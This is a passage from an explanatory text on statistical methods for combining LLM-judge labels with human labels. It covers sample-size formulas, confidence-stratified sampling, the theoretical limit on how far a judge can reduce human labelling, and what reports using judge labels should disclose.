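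The project first works out how many human ratings it would need without a judge, *n*\*. It also needs *R*², the squared correlation between people's ratings and the predictions, which usually comes from a pilot study. Kim's variance formula can then be rearranged to give the number of human ratings:

*n* = *N*(1 − *R*²) / (*N*/*n*\* − *R*²)

In Kim's example, *R*² is 0.70 and a study would need 200 human ratings without a judge. Adding 400 judge ratings reduces that number to 93, and adding 2,000 reduces it to 65. More judge ratings can never reduce it below *n*(1 − *R*²), where *n* is the number needed without a judge, so the minimum here is 60. If *R*² is only 0.1, using a judge reduces the number of human ratings very little.

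For the harmful posts, *R*² is about 0.43, so matching the precision of 300 human labels takes 174 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. At the illustrative budget's prices of $0.50 per human label and $0.01 per judge label, that costs $187, compared with $150 for the 300 human labels. The same precision costs $112 if the judge labels a random 2,000 posts and people label 184 of them. Having the judge label every post can therefore waste money when a project needs only an overall rate.

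The pilot has to be blind as well. With the influenced labels in the earlier table, *R*² would appear to be 0.79, and the formula would give a sample size of 65 human labels instead of 174. A small pilot can overestimate *R*² even if it is blind, so Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. In Kim's example, if *R*² were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the 65 ratings would be equivalent to only about 126 human ratings, not 200.

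Kim also suggests having people rate more of the items on which the judge predicts badly. With 500 items of an easy type (*R*² = 0.8) and 500 of a hard one (*R*² = 0.3), the best plan has people rate 33 easy items and 61 hard ones, 94 in total. Kim compares this with a plan that needs 195, but that plan has people rate mostly easy items. Sampling both types at the same rate would need about 101, so the realistic saving is around 7%. The largest saving in Kim's comparisons was 12.9%.

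### Random samples and confidence

The judge's confidence can help to design the sample too, as long as the project doesn't look only at uncertain items. In the earlier calibration table, the judge was right on 55%, 70% and 86% of its low-, medium- and high-confidence labels. A team that checks 50 labels from each band and takes a plain average will put the judge's accuracy at about 70%. Weighting each band by its share of the labels gives the right answer:

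0.1 × 55% + 0.2 × 70% + 0.7 × 86% = 79.7%

The correction works even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, because the scores are used only to sort the labels into groups. A project that uses routing can do the same if every automatically accepted item also has a known chance of going to a person.

In October 2026, Choi, Kuai and colleagues tested this kind of sampling on answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, using the answer key in place of human checkers. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence and estimated its accuracy, which was 80.5%, from 200 checked answers. The typical error was 4.6 percentage points when they took equal numbers from each group, and 2.5 when they sampled each group in proportion to its size. A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence improved the estimate slightly with proportional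 sampling but made it much worse with equal numbers.

They then asked whether a judge would reduce the human work further. Eight models judged each other's answers, making 56 pairs of judge and judged model. For each pair, the researchers compared the number of human labels needed to calibrate the judge with the number needed to measure accuracy directly by random sampling. The judge saved human labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs, and in no pairs on a second benchmark that included images.

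Using a judge helped most when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where direct checking would have needed 1.45 times as many human labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it as a judge would have needed four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 is right so often that a judge can reach 80% accuracy by approving every answer, and such a judge is useless for estimating how many answers are wrong.

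Fees further reduce the number of pairs in which a judge is worth using. GPT-5.5 would pay for itself as Llama's judge if a human label cost more than about 9 cents, but in the least favourable of the six pairs, a human label would have to cost $21.55.

These results understate how useful judges are in general, because the comparison used the sensitivity and specificity correction. With enough data, tuned prediction-powered inference is never less precise than the human sample alone. In another respect, the comparison favours judges, because it assumes that the project can choose how many correct and incorrect answers to label. A project can't know which answers are correct until someone has checked them.

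### Why a judge may at most halve the human work

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that no unbiased method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half when the judge agrees with the true labels at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the model being evaluated answers correctly. The result assumes that each of the model's answers is either right or wrong, and that the project has true labels for a random sample and the judge's yes-or-no verdicts on as many answers as it likes.

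The proof has two steps. The first shows that no unbiased method is more precise than tuned prediction-powered inference, which makes each true label worth at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

labels, where *ρ* is the correlation between the true labels and the judge's verdicts. The second shows that *ρ*² can't exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model. Intuitively, the project is trying to count the model's mistakes with an instrument that makes at least as many mistakes of its own.

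Halving the number of human labels needed is the best case. If the model and the judge are both right 90% of the time, and the judge is too harsh as often as it is too lenient, *ρ*² is about 0.2. Each human label then counts as 1.25 labels, so 320 are needed instead of 400. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when the leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B.

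The limit depends only on how the judge compares with the model being tested. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. This can happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a strong model judges a weak one. More informative verdicts, such as probabilities, also helped in the experiments, but a similar limit applies to prediction-powered inference.

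The same algebra applies to ordinary labelling with two categories. The limit holds when the judge is no more accurate than someone who gives every item the most common label. That person's accuracy rises from 50% when the categories are balanced to nearly 100% when one is very rare. If 2% of posts are threats, labelling every post "not a threat" is right 98% of the time, so the limit applies to a judge that is right 97% of the time, and at least half of the human labels are still needed.

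### What a report on judge labels should disclose

Readers can't assess a corrected figure without knowing how the project produced it. *LLJ Cards*, which Chehbouni and colleagues published in September 2026, is a set of 45 questions for people who use judges. It has five parts, or cards:

- **Context:** the purpose, the items, the intended audience, and who might be affected.
- **Evaluation criteria:** what the labels should measure, where the criteria came from and what they leave out.
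- **Prototyping:** which models and prompts the project tried, how they performed, whether the test set included hard cases, and why tuning stopped.
- **Pipeline:** the exact model version and date of access, its settings, the full prompt, the cost, and how the program turned replies into scores.
- **Evaluation:** how the project checked the labels, results broken down by group, known limitations, and the harm that wrong labels could do.

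The prototyping questions matter because a project that tries twenty prompts and reports only the best will make its judge look better than it is. The maintenance questions are useful because a provider can change or withdraw a model. Balog and colleagues report that Microsoft's Bing regularly compares its judge's labels with those of trained assessors, a sensible precaution for any judge in long-term use.

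None of the 45 questions covers whether the people who supplied the reference labels had already seen the judge's labels, so a project can answer all of them and still publish the 26.7% in the earlier example. Fiedler's checklist also omits blinding, though it covers more of the statistics: sensitivity, specificity and *J* with confidence intervals, the size of the human sample, whether several systems shared it, and which sources of uncertainty the intervals include.

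A short statement could summarise the results for the harmful posts. The judge flagged 30% of 10,000 posts. People who had not seen its labels labelled a random sample of 300, and tuned prediction-powered inference gave a corrected rate of 20%, with a 95% interval from 16.5% to 23.5%. In the sample, the judge flagged 54 of the 60 harmful posts and did not flag 204 of the 240 harmless ones. The individual labels in the dataset remain uncorrected.
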